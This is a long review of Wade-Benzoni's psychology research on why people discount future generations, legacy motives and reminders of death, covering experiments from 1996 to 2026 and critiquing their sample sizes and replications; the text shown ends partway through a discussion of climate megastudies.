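# Wade-Benzoni on legacy motives and concern for future generations

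## Why people discount future generations: the studies of 1996 to 2008

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, a psychologist at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, studies decisions whose consequences fall on people who come later, such as a government's decision to borrow or a manager's decision to run down a firm shortly before retiring. She asks what people actually do in these situations, and what leads them to sacrifice their own interests for successors who can never reward them. Philosophers have asked instead what people living now owe to those who follow them, and economists have asked how to divide resources most efficiently between the two. Wade-Benzoni calls the willingness to make such sacrifices without material incentive "intergenerational beneficence."

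Wade-Benzoni uses the term "intergenerational dilemma" for a decision that sets the interests of the people making it against those of people who come later. In *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior*, a review of the first decade of this research, Wade-Benzoni and Tost (2009) give two conditions that define such a dilemma. First, later generations have no voice in the decision. Second, the people who make it have left before the consequences arrive, through death, retirement or, as Fox, Tost and Wade-Benzoni (2010) add, some other detachment from the group. The second condition separates these decisions from ordinary social dilemmas, in which someone who wastes water during a drought, for example, is still there when the reservoir runs dry.

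In this research, a "generation" is any person or group that holds a role for a time and then gives way to another, such as successive chief executives or successive participants in a laboratory study. Researchers can therefore study the subject by experiment, since they can create two generations in an afternoon. It also means that much of the evidence concerns successors who are already alive and will take over within hours or months.

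### Delay, distance and affinity

People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it (delay discounting), and less when it goes to somebody else (social discounting). A person might work an hour to earn $10 but only a few minutes to earn $10 for a stranger. People discount a benefit to a future generation for both reasons. Wade-Benzoni calls this intergenerational discounting, which means preferring a smaller benefit for oneself now to a larger one for others later.

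Suppose a delay halves the value of money to the decider, and giving it to a stranger halves the value again. Then $100 for a later stranger is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 = $25 to the decider, who would rather take $30 now. At these weights, the decider turns down any sacrifice that brings the successor less than four times what the decider gives up. This matters when the stakes grow over time. Money invested today may be worth much more to the people who inherit it, and buried toxic waste may poison their drinking water decades later. The numbers and the multiplication are only illustrative. Wade-Benzoni's own model is a diagram of influences with plus and minus signs on the arrows, and it does not commit her to any formula.

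Wade-Benzoni tested the effect of delay directly in 2008. She gave each participant $7 to divide with a person who would take part in the study later. She told half of the participants that this person was coming the same day, and the other half that the person was coming in six months. The person was a stranger in both cases, so only the delay differed. Participants left more when the person was coming the same day. Wade-Benzoni and Tost report in their review that the difference was statistically significant, but they don't give its size. They report most of the early experiments this way, so the review tells us more about the direction of these effects than about their strength.

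The main social variable is affinity, a mixture of empathy with future people, taking their perspective and feeling connected to them. In a scenario based on the collapse of ocean fisheries, participants who felt more affinity with future fishers were also willing to leave more fish. This is a correlation, and it may arise only because generous people report more affinity. Wade-Benzoni argues that people can feel affinity with their successors without meeting them, as long as they see themselves and their successors as members of one lasting group.

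Later experiments support her on this. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered studies, whose plans the researchers fixed in advance. One used arbitrary groups (1,393 participants) and the other used nationality, Japanese or Chinese (1,781 participants). People chose the sustainable option more often when future members of their own group would benefit, and chose more selfishly when the benefit would go to the other group. An appeal to shared identity may therefore do little to help future people whom the present generation sees as outsiders.

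Affinity and delay also interact. In another of the 2008 studies, Wade-Benzoni varied both in a money-allocation task, and people with high affinity and a short delay were significantly more generous than people in any of the other three conditions. The invented weights produce the same pattern. If high affinity and a short delay each restore full value, the four combinations are worth $100, $50, $50 and $25, so affinity adds $50 when the delay is short but only $25 when it is long.

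A companion survey about willingness to pay a gasoline tax is harder to interpret. According to Wade-Benzoni and Tost, affinity mattered more when people felt the consequences to be near in time, and distance in time mattered more when affinity was low. If affinity raises generosity and distance lowers it, these statements cannot both be true, because a larger gain from affinity at short distances implies a larger loss from distance when affinity is high. The experiment's results are consistent with the first statement. If that statement is right, affinity raises generosity least when the delay is longest.

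### What givers and receivers think fair

Discounting suggests that people care too little about their successors, but the fairness experiments suggest that people may also give successors too little while sincerely believing they have treated them well. Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman had already documented this kind of bias in 1996 in ordinary social dilemmas, where people tend to think it fair that they get the larger share.

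Wade-Benzoni, Hernandez, Medvec and Messick (2008), in *In fairness to future generations*, looked for the same bias between generations. They asked people how much it would be fair for one generation to leave to the next. Some answered as the generation leaving the resources, some as the generation receiving them, and some as neutral advisers with no stake in the outcome. Givers thought it fair to leave less than receivers thought it fair to get. Either group could have been biased, since both had a stake, but the advisers' answers were close to the receivers' and differed significantly from the givers'. Wade-Benzoni and her colleagues therefore attributed the bias to the givers.

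The inference depends on treating the advisers as a standard of fairness, but an adviser can be generous without giving anything up. Still, the result suggests that asking the present generation to be fair may change little if its members already think they are. The authors conclude that inequity between generations can arise even when people are trying to divide resources fairly.

### Uncertainty and power

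In the 2008 fairness experiments, uncertainty about the future made people more generous to their successors, but only when those successors might get nothing at all. When successors were sure to get something and only the amount was in doubt, uncertainty made no difference. Earlier research on self-interest gave reason to expect that uncertainty would make this bias worse, because people used uncertain consequences as an excuse. A giver can suppose that things will turn out better than predicted, or that new technology will solve the problem.

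The researchers suggest that a decision that may leave others with nothing makes the decider feel powerful, and that power over entirely helpless people brings a sense of responsibility for them. To test this, they prompted some participants to feel powerful. Those participants reported a fairly strong sense of responsibility whether uncertainty was high or low. Among the rest, people facing high uncertainty felt about as responsible as those given the power prompt, while people facing low uncertainty felt significantly less responsible. This pattern is consistent with uncertainty and power working through the same mechanism, but also with a limit to how responsible people say they feel.

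The finding about power was surprising because much earlier work had found that powerful people take more for themselves. Wade-Benzoni and Tost reconcile the two using the dictator game, an experiment in which one player divides money and the other must accept the result. Players tend to treat a weak opponent competitively, but become more considerate when the other side, like future generations, cannot retaliate at all. They acknowledge in their review that these effects still needed replication.

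The account also has some internal tension. To explain why affinity works best over short delays, Wade-Benzoni and Tost suggest that people give more when they feel confident that giving will have an effect. The chance that successors will receive nothing should weaken that confidence, yet it raised generosity. One way to resolve this is to separate two kinds of doubt. Doubt about whether a fishery will survive gives people a reason for restraint if its survival depends on how much they take, but discourages restraint if the fishery may collapse whatever they do. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) raise a further doubt, which is that people in the distant future are hypothetical and it is unclear how anyone today could best help them. The 2008 result gives little reason to expect this sort of uncertainty to make people generous.

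Tost, Wade-Benzoni and Johnson (2015), in *Noblesse oblige emerges (with time)*, followed up the power finding with four experiments. Phillips (2015), in *Power can increase generosity to future generations, according to research*, gives the designs of three:

- Half of 222 participants wrote about a time when they had power over others. They then favored a charity with long-term benefits over one that met an immediate need. The other half showed no preference.
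- Half of 465 participants did the same writing task, and everyone then made choices about a possible $1,000 bonus, payable now or in a larger amount later, to themselves or to another participant. Recalling power made people more likely to defer the bonus to someone else in the future.
- In a sample of 165 people working in groups, those who controlled the assignment of tasks allocated more of their possible future lottery winnings to a teammate than those who did not.

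Across the experiments, the researchers traced the effect to a feeling of obligation to look after others' long-term interests. The evidence about sacrifice is less clear. In the charity study, the money goes to a good cause either way, so participants show which beneficiaries they favor without having to give anything up. Wade-Benzoni's definition of beneficence requires more than this preference.

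Real decision makers also seldom have the absolute power the theory assumes. A manager may control what is left for successors but answers to the company, and Wade-Benzoni and Tost admit they do not know whether the manager would then feel responsible toward the successors or the company. Many of the largest dilemmas require collective action. One person who burns less fuel achieves almost nothing for future generations unless many others do the same, and people deciding on behalf of a group are often more selfish than people deciding alone. In a 1997 experiment by Kristina Diekmann that the review describes, individuals who had worked alone claimed less than half of a shared payment when their claims were public, while those who had worked in groups claimed more than half for their group whether or not anyone could see.

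### Paying it forward

Ordinary cooperation depends heavily on reciprocity, which seems to be missing between generations. In the biologist Robert Trivers's account of reciprocal altruism, cheaters benefit whenever their victims cannot respond, and future generations never can. Wade-Benzoni (2002) proposed in *A golden rule over time* that people reciprocate anyway, by treating their successors as their predecessors treated them. She called this intergenerational reciprocity and tested it in four studies.

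Participants with generous predecessors often said they felt obliged to repay a debt. They also took their predecessors' behavior as a sign of what was normal. Both mechanisms can work in reverse, so that a selfish generation teaches the next one to be selfish. Based on the fairness experiments, Wade-Benzoni and Tost predict that people who believe they received less than their fair share will feel entitled to pass on less, even if their predecessors thought they were being fair.

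Chains of this kind may not last. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) ran a gift-giving game with large groups over many rounds. People passed gifts along, but the cooperation was short-lived.

Bang, Zhou Koval and Wade-Benzoni ran five studies to test whether people reciprocate the result they inherited or the goodwill behind it. Medical Xpress' *How past intentions influence generosity toward the future* (2018) summarizes the work. In one study, 80 participants learned that the previous person had left them either the maximum or minimum amount allowed. A 50/50 lottery then doubled that amount or wiped it out, so someone with a generous predecessor could still end up with nothing. People who believed their predecessor had been generous left more for the next person, regardless of what they had actually received.

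Generous intentions had the same effect in all five studies, including one about a fishery and another about an executive close to retirement. *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity* reports a similar influence of intentions in a dictator game. The claim that outcomes matter less has weaker support, at least in the lottery study. Its 80 participants were split evenly among four combinations of intention and luck, and about 20 people in each group is too few to rule out a modest effect of the money.

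Most of this evidence comes from games and role-play. In *Reflecting on past generations’ sacrifices doesn’t appear to make people more willing*, Hanne Watkins told Dolan (2020) that the "past generation" in such studies was usually an imaginary former head of a fishing company. She and Geoffrey Goodwin wanted to know whether the effect holds when people think about real past generations and a real problem, climate change.

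In *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation*, Watkins and Goodwin (2020) ran five online experiments with more than 1,500 Americans in total. Each had between 200 and 500 participants, according to UMass Amherst's *Asking if behavior can be changed on climate crisis*. One group wrote about sacrifices that past generations had made and that they now benefited from. The control group wrote about something trivial, such as past fashions.

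BPS Research Digest's *Thinking about past generations could help us tackle climate change* (2019) describes several of the experiments. In the first, with 200 participants, reflecting on sacrifice increased both gratitude toward past generations and a sense of obligation toward future ones, but people did not rate environmental issues as any more important. In a later experiment, it had no significant effect on whether people said they would give money or pay more tax to help the environment. When the researchers specified the sacrifices of World War II, participants felt grateful and rated their own generation as less worthy, but even their sense of obligation did not rise significantly. When all five experiments were pooled, willingness to make sacrifices for the environment did show a statistically significant increase, but Watkins described it as tiny and doubted that it was large enough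 to be useful.

A larger, preregistered test produced much the same result. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, gave 514 people the original instructions about past sacrifices and compared them with 552 who wrote about their daily routine. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

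| Outcome | Control average | Change after reflecting on sacrifice | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to future generations (1–7) | 5.17 | +0.29 | 0.22 |
| Intentions to act for the environment (1–6) | 2.94 | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Support for environmental policies (1–6) | 4.49 | +0.03 | 0.02 |
| Donation from a possible $10 prize | $3.31 | +$0.16 | 0.05 |

Only the first two changes are statistically significant. The confidence interval for donations runs from 21 cents less than the control group to 54 cents more, so the exercise might affect giving, but probably not by much. Reflecting on the darker side of history does not seem to work better. Higgins and Kilpatrick, in *Reflecting on a Difficult Past Does Not Influence Pro-Environmental Attitudes or Behaviours*, found no effect on attitudes or behaviours.

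One result seems to point the other way. In both research programs, people who feel more responsible toward future generations are also more willing to make sacrifices for them, and Syropoulos and colleagues calculate from this link that the added sense of responsibility accounted for about 20 cents in donations. But the researchers could randomly assign only the writing task, not how responsible people felt, so the link between feeling responsible and giving is a correlation. People who already cared about the future would feel more responsible and give more even without the writing task.

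## Burdens, reminders of death and the legacy motive: 2006 to 2012

In the studies described so far, people give up less for their successors the longer those successors have to wait for the benefit. In *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, Wade-Benzoni (2006) predicted an exception: people who have just thought about death will do more for future generations than for needy people alive today.

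Wade-Benzoni's argument rests on a kind of self-interest. A gift to people alive now has most of its effect during the giver's lifetime, while a gift to future generations may still do good after the giver dies. Someone who wants to leave a mark on the world may therefore value the second gift more because its benefits are delayed.

Fox, Tost and Wade-Benzoni (2010), in *The Legacy Motive*, define a legacy as an enduring meaning attached to a person's identity and shown in that person's effect on others after death. The legacy motive is the wish to have such an effect or to be remembered well. In business, it is often the wish to leave the organization stronger than one found it.

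### Why death might make people generous

The link to death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people want to survive but know they will die. They manage the resulting anxiety by attaching themselves to things that outlast them, such as a family, a nation or a church, so a reminder of death should strengthen the attachment. Psychologists call the state that follows such a reminder "mortality salience" and usually produce it with a short reading or writing task.

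Wade-Benzoni and Tost add the anthropologist Ernest Becker's idea that people fear death less than they fear dying without having mattered. Helping successors gives people a way to matter after they die, and it offers more of this symbolic survival than helping contemporaries does. Wade-Benzoni and Tost therefore suggest that when the recipient is alive now, a reminder of death may push people toward literal self-protection, so that they keep more for themselves. The theory predicts a shift in who benefits, without implying that people become more generous overall.

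People can also satisfy the wish for a legacy without helping future generations, for example by having children, writing a book or putting their name on a building. Earlier terror management experiments show how much responses to reminders of death depend on what a person already values. The reminders made liberals more tolerant but had no such effect on conservatives. They also increased risky driving among people who took pride in their driving, and made Americans more materialistic. So an appeal to legacy needs an audience that already sees helping successors as an achievement.

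Wade-Benzoni and Tost also suggest, as a question for future research, that a longer delay might make people more generous still once they are thinking about their legacy. One reason is that a more distant effect extends the self further into the future. Another comes from research on how people think about distant events. A student may look forward to a lecture three months away because the topic interests her, then skip it on the day because she doesn't want to walk across campus. Similarly, people considering a distant legacy may think more about how good it would be than about whether they can achieve it. If this is right, the legacy motive might be strongest over the long delays at which people usually discount benefits most, but it would work partly by distracting them from whether their sacrifice will do any good.

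### Burdens and benefits

A legacy can also be bad. Wade-Benzoni and Tost illustrate this with the story of Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, who is said to have read his own obituary in 1888 after a French newspaper confused him with his dead brother. The obituary called him a merchant of death. He later left almost all of his fortune to fund the Nobel Prizes.

If people care about avoiding a bad legacy, they should be especially careful about the harm they leave behind. Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky tested this in *Leaving a legacy* (2010), using six experiments that compared benefits, such as money or fuel, with burdens, such as debt or waste. Being generous means consuming less of a benefit to leave more for successors, or dealing with more of a burden oneself. People were more generous when they allocated burdens. They also reported more concern about their legacy, more guilt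 and shame, and a greater sense of responsibility for future generations and affinity with them.

Research on negotiation had found the opposite, that negotiators become more selfish and competitive when dividing burdens than when dividing benefits. Wade-Benzoni and Tost attribute the difference to the responsibility people feel toward powerless successors, because people seem reluctant to impose something unpleasant on those who cannot refuse it.

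The researchers connect this reluctance to omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. People think it worse to lie than to withhold the truth, for example, even when they believe the intention to deceive was the same. Using up a fuel reserve looks like an omission, because the manager has failed to save something for successors, whereas burying toxic waste is an action that harms them.

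Wade-Benzoni and Tost deny that this is simply a framing effect. A framing experiment changes only how an outcome is described, as when a treatment that saves 90 patients out of 100 is said to lose 10. But receiving less fuel and receiving toxic waste are different outcomes.

This defense works for the experiments, in which the researchers decide what one generation passes to the next. Real decisions are often less clear. Burning coal, for example, uses up a benefit and leaves a burden, carbon dioxide, so a campaigner can truthfully emphasize either. The experiments suggest that people would sacrifice more if the campaigner emphasized the burden. But the experiments compare different resources, so they do not show that a change of emphasis alone would have this effect.

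Loss aversion is another possible explanation. People generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so a burden may harm successors more than the lack of a benefit of the same nominal size, and a considerate person would respond to that. But the person deciding also dislikes losses, and takes one on by dealing with the burden now. Loss aversion alone therefore doesn't predict what they will decide.

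The difference between burdens and benefits also appeared only when the decision affected the future and the decider had to give something up for others. This counts against the simpler explanation that people just dislike handing out unpleasant things, because that dislike should appear in any allocation of burdens.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. Ethical concern statistically accounted for the difference in generosity (a result called mediation), but this link is only a correlation, as it was for the sense of responsibility in the studies of past sacrifices. Burdens also increased guilt, responsibility, affinity and concern with legacy together, so it is hard to isolate the contribution of any one.

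### The 2012 experiments

Wade-Benzoni, Tost, Hernandez and Larrick tested the prediction about death directly in two experiments, published in 2012 as *It's only a matter of time*. They reported that a reminder of death reversed the usual preference for helping people in the present over people in the future.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future* describes the first experiment. Each of 54 students read a short news article, about either a death in an aircraft accident or a Russian mathematician, and commented on its writing style. They then learned they would be entered in a lottery for $1,000 and could promise part of any winnings to a charity. Some read that the charity met people's immediate needs, and others that it made lasting improvements that would benefit communities in the future.

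Russell James, a professor of charitable financial planning, gives average gifts for all four groups in an article for MarketSmart, a fundraising vendor. One of his averages differs from the Association's, and the table shows both versions. He also says that the students did writing exercises about death or dental pain, while the Association describes news articles. The Association's version is more likely to be correct, since it includes the articles' headlines and Time's *Why Thinking About Your Death May Prompt You to Save the Planet*, which includes interviews with two of the researchers, also describes the articles.

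| Group | Charity helping people now | Charity helping people in the future | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No death reminder | $258 | $100 | $179 |
| Death reminder, according to MarketSmart | $81 | $236 | $158.50 |
| Death reminder, according to the Association for Psychological Science | $40 | $236 | $138 |

The last column assumes that equal numbers of students saw each charity. In either version, students reminded of death gave more to the future charity and much less to the present one, and the average gift did not rise. *Legacy in Mind*, an Association for Psychological Science column about the research, says that volunteers thinking about death gave much more than the others. That is true only of gifts to the future charity, and even those were slightly smaller than the control group's gifts to the present charity.

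Wade-Benzoni and Tost had described the same pattern in their 2009 review, including the drop in generosity to contemporaries. The pattern fits their theory well, but it weakens the practical case for using death reminders to help future generations, because on these figures much of the money would otherwise have gone to people in need today.

The students were also promising money they probably would not win. If one of the 54 won the prize, a promise of $236 cost the student about $4.40 on average. The promise still involved some sacrifice, unlike choosing between two charities with someone else's money, but it shows little about what people would do if it cost them a lot.

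The larger problem is the small sample. Fifty-four students were divided among four groups, leaving 13 or 14 in each. With groups that small, the true difference between two of them has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few psychological interventions have effects that large. Significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the effect, so the dollar figures in the table are probably poor estimates.

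In the second experiment, 71 people recruited online read one of the same two articles and then imagined being vice president of an energy firm that had discovered a cheap and efficient new energy source. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, they had to divide the energy between their own organization's present use and one other recipient. That recipient was another organization that would benefit immediately for some participants, another that would benefit later for others, and their own organization in the future for the rest. The researchers told everyone that the other recipient would make better use of the energy.

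Including their own organization in the future was sensible because saving energy for oneself involves delay but no gift to others, so it can help separate a wish to benefit successors from ordinary patience. As in the first experiment, people who had read about the fatal accident gave more to future recipients than to present ones, relative to the control group. They also gave more to other parts of the company.

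Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I felt an affinity with the other subsidiary." People who felt more affinity gave more to future recipients, and the researchers concluded that thoughts of death had made people want to connect with those who would come later. But participants rated their affinity after allocating the energy, and someone who had just given another group a large share might report more affinity with it for that reason. The samples were small too, with about 12 people for each combination of article and recipient.

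### Attempts to find the effect again

No one appears to have published a direct replication of either 2012 experiment. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) ran the closest test of the same idea in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*. They asked 299 Americans whether the needs of current or future generations should have higher priority. Before answering, participants wrote about their own death, a visit to the dentist or a trip to buy groceries. The researchers included the dentist group to separate the effect of thinking about death from the effect of feeling bad, and that group reported about as much negative emotion as the death group.

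Among participants who wrote about death, 63.2% put future generations first, compared with 51.5% of those who wrote about the dentist and 45.7% of those who wrote about groceries. Only the difference between death and groceries was statistically significant. The difference between death and the dentist is more informative, and it was about 12 percentage points in the predicted direction (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 25). This is compatible with either a useful effect of thinking about death or no effect. Neither answer required participants to give anything up.

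The same participants rated the importance of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets for 2030 that include ending poverty and combating climate change. Those who had written about death rated the social goals as less important than both other groups did, and the ecological goals as less important than the grocery group did. This could be another sign of a shift away from contemporaries, since the goals have a near deadline. But it is discouraging for anyone hoping to use reminders of death to build support for environmental policy.

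Bruine de Bruin and Ulqinaku provide better evidence about real giving. Their national sample of 5,376 people was about 100 times the size of the lottery experiment's, and the decision involved actual money. People reminded of death donated 25 cents more of a possible $5. This is a small increase in giving, whereas the lottery figures show only a change in who received the gifts. The result therefore supports the general claim that thoughts of death can make people more generous, but gives little support to the specific claim about future recipients.

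Other researchers have tested whether thoughts of death simply make people more patient. If so, more generous treatment of future recipients might have nothing to do with legacy. In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, Kelley and Schmeichel (2015) had 118 students write about death or a painful dental procedure and then choose between a hypothetical $50 now and larger amounts in three months. Students who had written about death were willing to wait for $66.67 on average, while the others wanted $72.84. The money was for themselves, so legacy could hardly explain the difference.

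Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, repeated this experiment with 189 people, using the same questions and a preregistered plan. They found no significant effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction (*p* = .088). A second, standard measure of discounting showed no difference either. They also found that Kelley and Schmeichel had mistakenly assigned a discount rate of 1.1 to students who never chose the delayed money, on a scale where 1 means no discounting. The correct figure is (50/105)⁴, or about 0.05, which means very heavy discounting. Correcting the error made the original effect somewhat larger (*d* = 0.58 instead of 0.49), so it doesn't explain why the replication failed.

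This failure weakens the support for the patience explanation, but it does not clearly help the legacy account, because it also adds to the doubts about whether a brief reminder of death reliably changes decisions about the future. In the same paper, Tunney and Raybould replicated the effect of a different method, in which people vividly imagined future events, such as a holiday or an injury, before each choice. Both pleasant and unpleasant events made people more willing to wait. Perhaps thinking about the future in detail matters more than thinking about death, although this experiment too concerned people's own money.

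The type of reminder may also matter. Kelley and Schmeichel discuss an earlier study in which an article about violence and death made people prefer immediate rewards, especially if they had grown up poor. They suggest that thinking about one's own death increases concern for the future, while reading about general dangers increases concern for the present. The 2012 experiments don't fully fit this explanation, because participants read about a stranger's death and became more generous to future recipients.

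Terror management research has also had trouble with replication. Many Labs 4, a project with 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, repeated a classic experiment in which thinking about death had made Americans favor a writer who praised their country over one who criticized it. The project found no effect. Defenders of the theory objected that it had departed from its planned sample sizes, and that this could have hidden a real effect. A later Bayesian reanalysis tried many different rules for including participants and laboratories, and most versions still favored no effect. A registered replication in 2025 did confirm that tasks of this kind can bring thoughts of death to mind, so the doubt is about what those thoughts then lead people to do.

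These results bear only indirectly on decisions about successors. Many Labs 4 measured whether people defend their country, and a reminder of death could shift people's giving toward the future without making them more patriotic. But the legacy account borrows a premise from terror management theory, that people respond to thoughts of death by attaching themselves to something lasting. Many Labs 4 was a large study and did not find this response in its best-known form, which is a reason to expect less from two small experiments that depend on the same premise.

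None of this shows that the legacy motive is weak. The 2012 experiments varied whether people had read about a death, and the researchers inferred the wish for a legacy from what people did next. People may care deeply about their legacy even if a news article about an accident does little to activate that concern. Asking them about it directly would be a better test. It would also avoid reminding them of death, which can cause anxiety and harm well-being, as the Association for Psychological Science mentions in its account of the research.

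## Asking people to think about their legacy: trials from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 researchers began asking people directly about their legacy, without first reminding them of death. Participants wrote about how they hoped to be remembered, and the researchers then measured what they were willing to give. This method is easy to use outside the laboratory because a charity can ask its donors the same question.

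### An essay about being remembered

In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) first surveyed 245 Americans. The quarter who cared most about their legacy offered an environmental charity an average of $3.41 from a possible $10 bonus, compared with $1.75 from the quarter who cared least. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers then ran an experiment with 312 other people.

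One group spent about six and a half minutes writing a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The instructions suggested thinking about ways to have a positive impact, such as skills or knowledge they would teach others. The other group did not write an essay. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of the bonus to donate.

| Outcome | No essay | Essay | *d* |
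|---|---|---|---|
| Concern with legacy (1–6) | 4.19 | 4.47 | 0.27 |
| Beliefs about climate change (1–7) | 5.11 | 5.39 | 0.23 |
| Intentions to act on climate change (1–6) | 2.73 | 3.05 | 0.36 |
| Donation from a possible $10 bonus | $2.31 | $3.34 | 0.34 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and the effect on donations is about as large as the effect on intentions. Reflecting on past generations' sacrifices, by contrast, changed intentions but had almost no effect on donations. The sample was modest, so the true increase in donations could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 cents to $1.70. The gifts also cost participants little. In the survey, participants kept or gave away the bonus only if they won it in a lottery. If the experiment also had a single winner, promising $3.34 cost each person about one cent on average.

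The main weakness is that the control group wrote nothing. Writing for several minutes about one's good qualities might make people more generous, whether or not the topic is legacy. The essay group may also have guessed that the researchers wanted public-spirited answers. A control group that wrote an equally long essay on another flattering subject would have helped rule out both explanations.

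Zaval and colleagues measured concern with legacy at the end of the survey and tested whether it accounted for the other effects. It did so reasonably well for beliefs and intentions, but the evidence for donations was weak. One standard test gave *p* = .13, and on the standardized figures only about a tenth of the effect passed through concern with legacy. People also answered the legacy questions after deciding what to donate, so the donation could have influenced their answers.

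In follow-up experiments, the researchers found signs that the prompt works only when people feel some personal control over the outcome. They suggest that it may work partly by drawing people's attention to the future effects of their own actions. If so, it should work less well for problems that seem too large for one person to influence.

### Real money in a climate game

In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues put 180 people from an Australian university into 30 groups of six. Each player received $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 to a climate account in each of ten rounds. Players kept whatever they did not contribute.

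Each player also had a further $45 at risk. If the group's contributions reached $120, the $45 was safe. If not, there was a 90% chance of losing it. The three conditions, with ten groups in each, differed in what happened to this money and in what the players read:

- In the short-delay condition, successful players received the $45 in cash the next day.
- In the intergenerational condition, the researchers would spend the money on planting trees, which would store carbon for 80 years.
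- In the legacy condition, the money also went to trees, but players read three messages during the game.

In the short-delay condition, a player who contributes a fair share of $20 ends up with $65 if the group succeeds. If the group contributes nothing, it loses the $45 and each player ends up with $40. When the $45 goes to trees, contributing $20 leaves the player with $20 instead of $40, so cooperation costs $20 in cash, far more than in most of this research.

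| Condition | Groups reaching $120 | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 9 of 10 | $116.80 |
| Intergenerational | 2 of 10 | $77.20 |
| Legacy messages | 7 of 10 | $105.20 |

The messages seem to have closed most of the gap, but each condition had only ten groups. The researchers report a significant difference between seven successes and two (*p* = .033). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives *p* = .07. The difference in average contributions between the two tree-planting conditions is $28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$4 to $60.

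It is also unclear how much the result has to do with legacy. One message told players that death is certain and that their actions would outlive them, so this was partly another death-reminder experiment. Another stressed the helplessness of future generations, and the third described the sacrifices of soldiers in World War II. All three warned of the catastrophic effects of ignoring climate change. The other groups read no messages, and Hurlstone and colleagues chose not to check whether the messages had increased players' concern with their legacy, because asking might have revealed the study's purpose. Any persuasive appeal to protect the climate might therefore have worked as well.

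The researchers also compared the three messages. Groups contributed $32.00 in the rounds after the message about death, $34.00 after the one about power and $39.20 after the one about past sacrifice, against a baseline of $23.16 in the intergenerational condition. This baseline is too low. The three message figures cover all ten rounds and add up to $105.20. The baseline groups contributed $77.20 over ten rounds, so the correct baseline is a third of that, or $25.73. Each message therefore had a smaller effect than the published comparison implies.

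### From family to charity

In *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*, Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025) report four preregistered studies with 3,656 people in total. People who thought about their impact on future generations allocated more of their wealth to collective causes and less to their families. The researchers named the effect after Carnegie, an industrialist who gave away most of his fortune.

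In the first study described in the British Psychological Society's *Could reminding the rich of their legacy encourage charitable giving?* (2024), 1,524 parents divided an imaginary $100,000 among their grandchildren's education, an inheritance for their children, cancer research and scholarships. Beforehand, one group wrote about the lasting impact they would like to have on future generations, a second about how aware they were of other people's opinions of them, and a third about who they would be in the future. A fourth group wrote nothing. The legacy group gave more to the collective causes than any other group.

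The two other writing tasks make this a better test than the 2015 experiment. Writing about oneself or thinking about one's own future evidently did not have the same effect. However, the phrase "future generations" includes people outside the family, so some participants may have taken it as a hint about where the money should go.

The second study repeated the result. The legacy group was also more likely to place future generations in their "inner moral circle," meaning they thought future generations deserved the same moral consideration as loved ones. In the third study, with 486 participants, 23% of the legacy group pledged to donate to a charity, compared with 15% of the control group. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 1 to 15 percentage points. In the last study, the legacy group was more likely to give a $1 bonus to charity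 than to put it toward their children's future.

Only $1 per person of real money changed hands in these studies, and only the pledge involved money people might otherwise have spent on themselves. A parent who moves part of an imaginary $100,000 inheritance from children to cancer research gives up nothing more, because the inheritance was already a gift to people who come later. The studies are good evidence that a legacy prompt changes whom people want to help, but they provide less evidence about whether it makes people give up more. The same change in whom people want to help also seems to have happened in the 2012 lottery experiment, where gifts moved from present to future recipients.

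In *Study reveals how to unlock 'Andrew Carnegie Effect' to address societal issues* (Manne, 2023), Goya-Tocchetto describes the effect on individual giving as small to medium but argues that it could still matter across a large population. *From Telling a Life Story to Creating One*, by Goya-Tocchetto, Paek and Wade-Benzoni (2026), goes further and calls legacy prompts "highly effective." They propose that thinking about legacy makes future people seem closer and more concrete, which leads people to include them in their moral circle. This differs from Wade-Benzoni and Tost's 2009 suggestion that the legacy motive might grow stronger with distance, because people think about distant events more abstractly. If the newer account is right, legacy prompts should work best for future people whom participants can easily picture.

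### Letters to a future generation

Three megastudies, which compare many interventions in one experiment using the same outcomes, tested a related task. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Ezra Markowitz, who had worked on the 2015 essay study, proposed one of the 11 with Stylianos Syropoulos.

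Participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child as an adult in about 2055, opening a letter from them. They then wrote the letter, with instructions to describe everything they had done and wanted to do to protect the planet, and how they wanted future generations to remember them. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

The letter raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, with a 94% chance that the true effect was between 2.0 and 3.2. This was the largest increase from any of the 11 interventions. The increase was small, but average support was already about 72, and the letter worked for people with almost any initial level of belief in climate change.

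The researchers also measured how much work participants would do to fund real trees. They could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight. No intervention increased the number of trees, and the letter appeared to reduce it.

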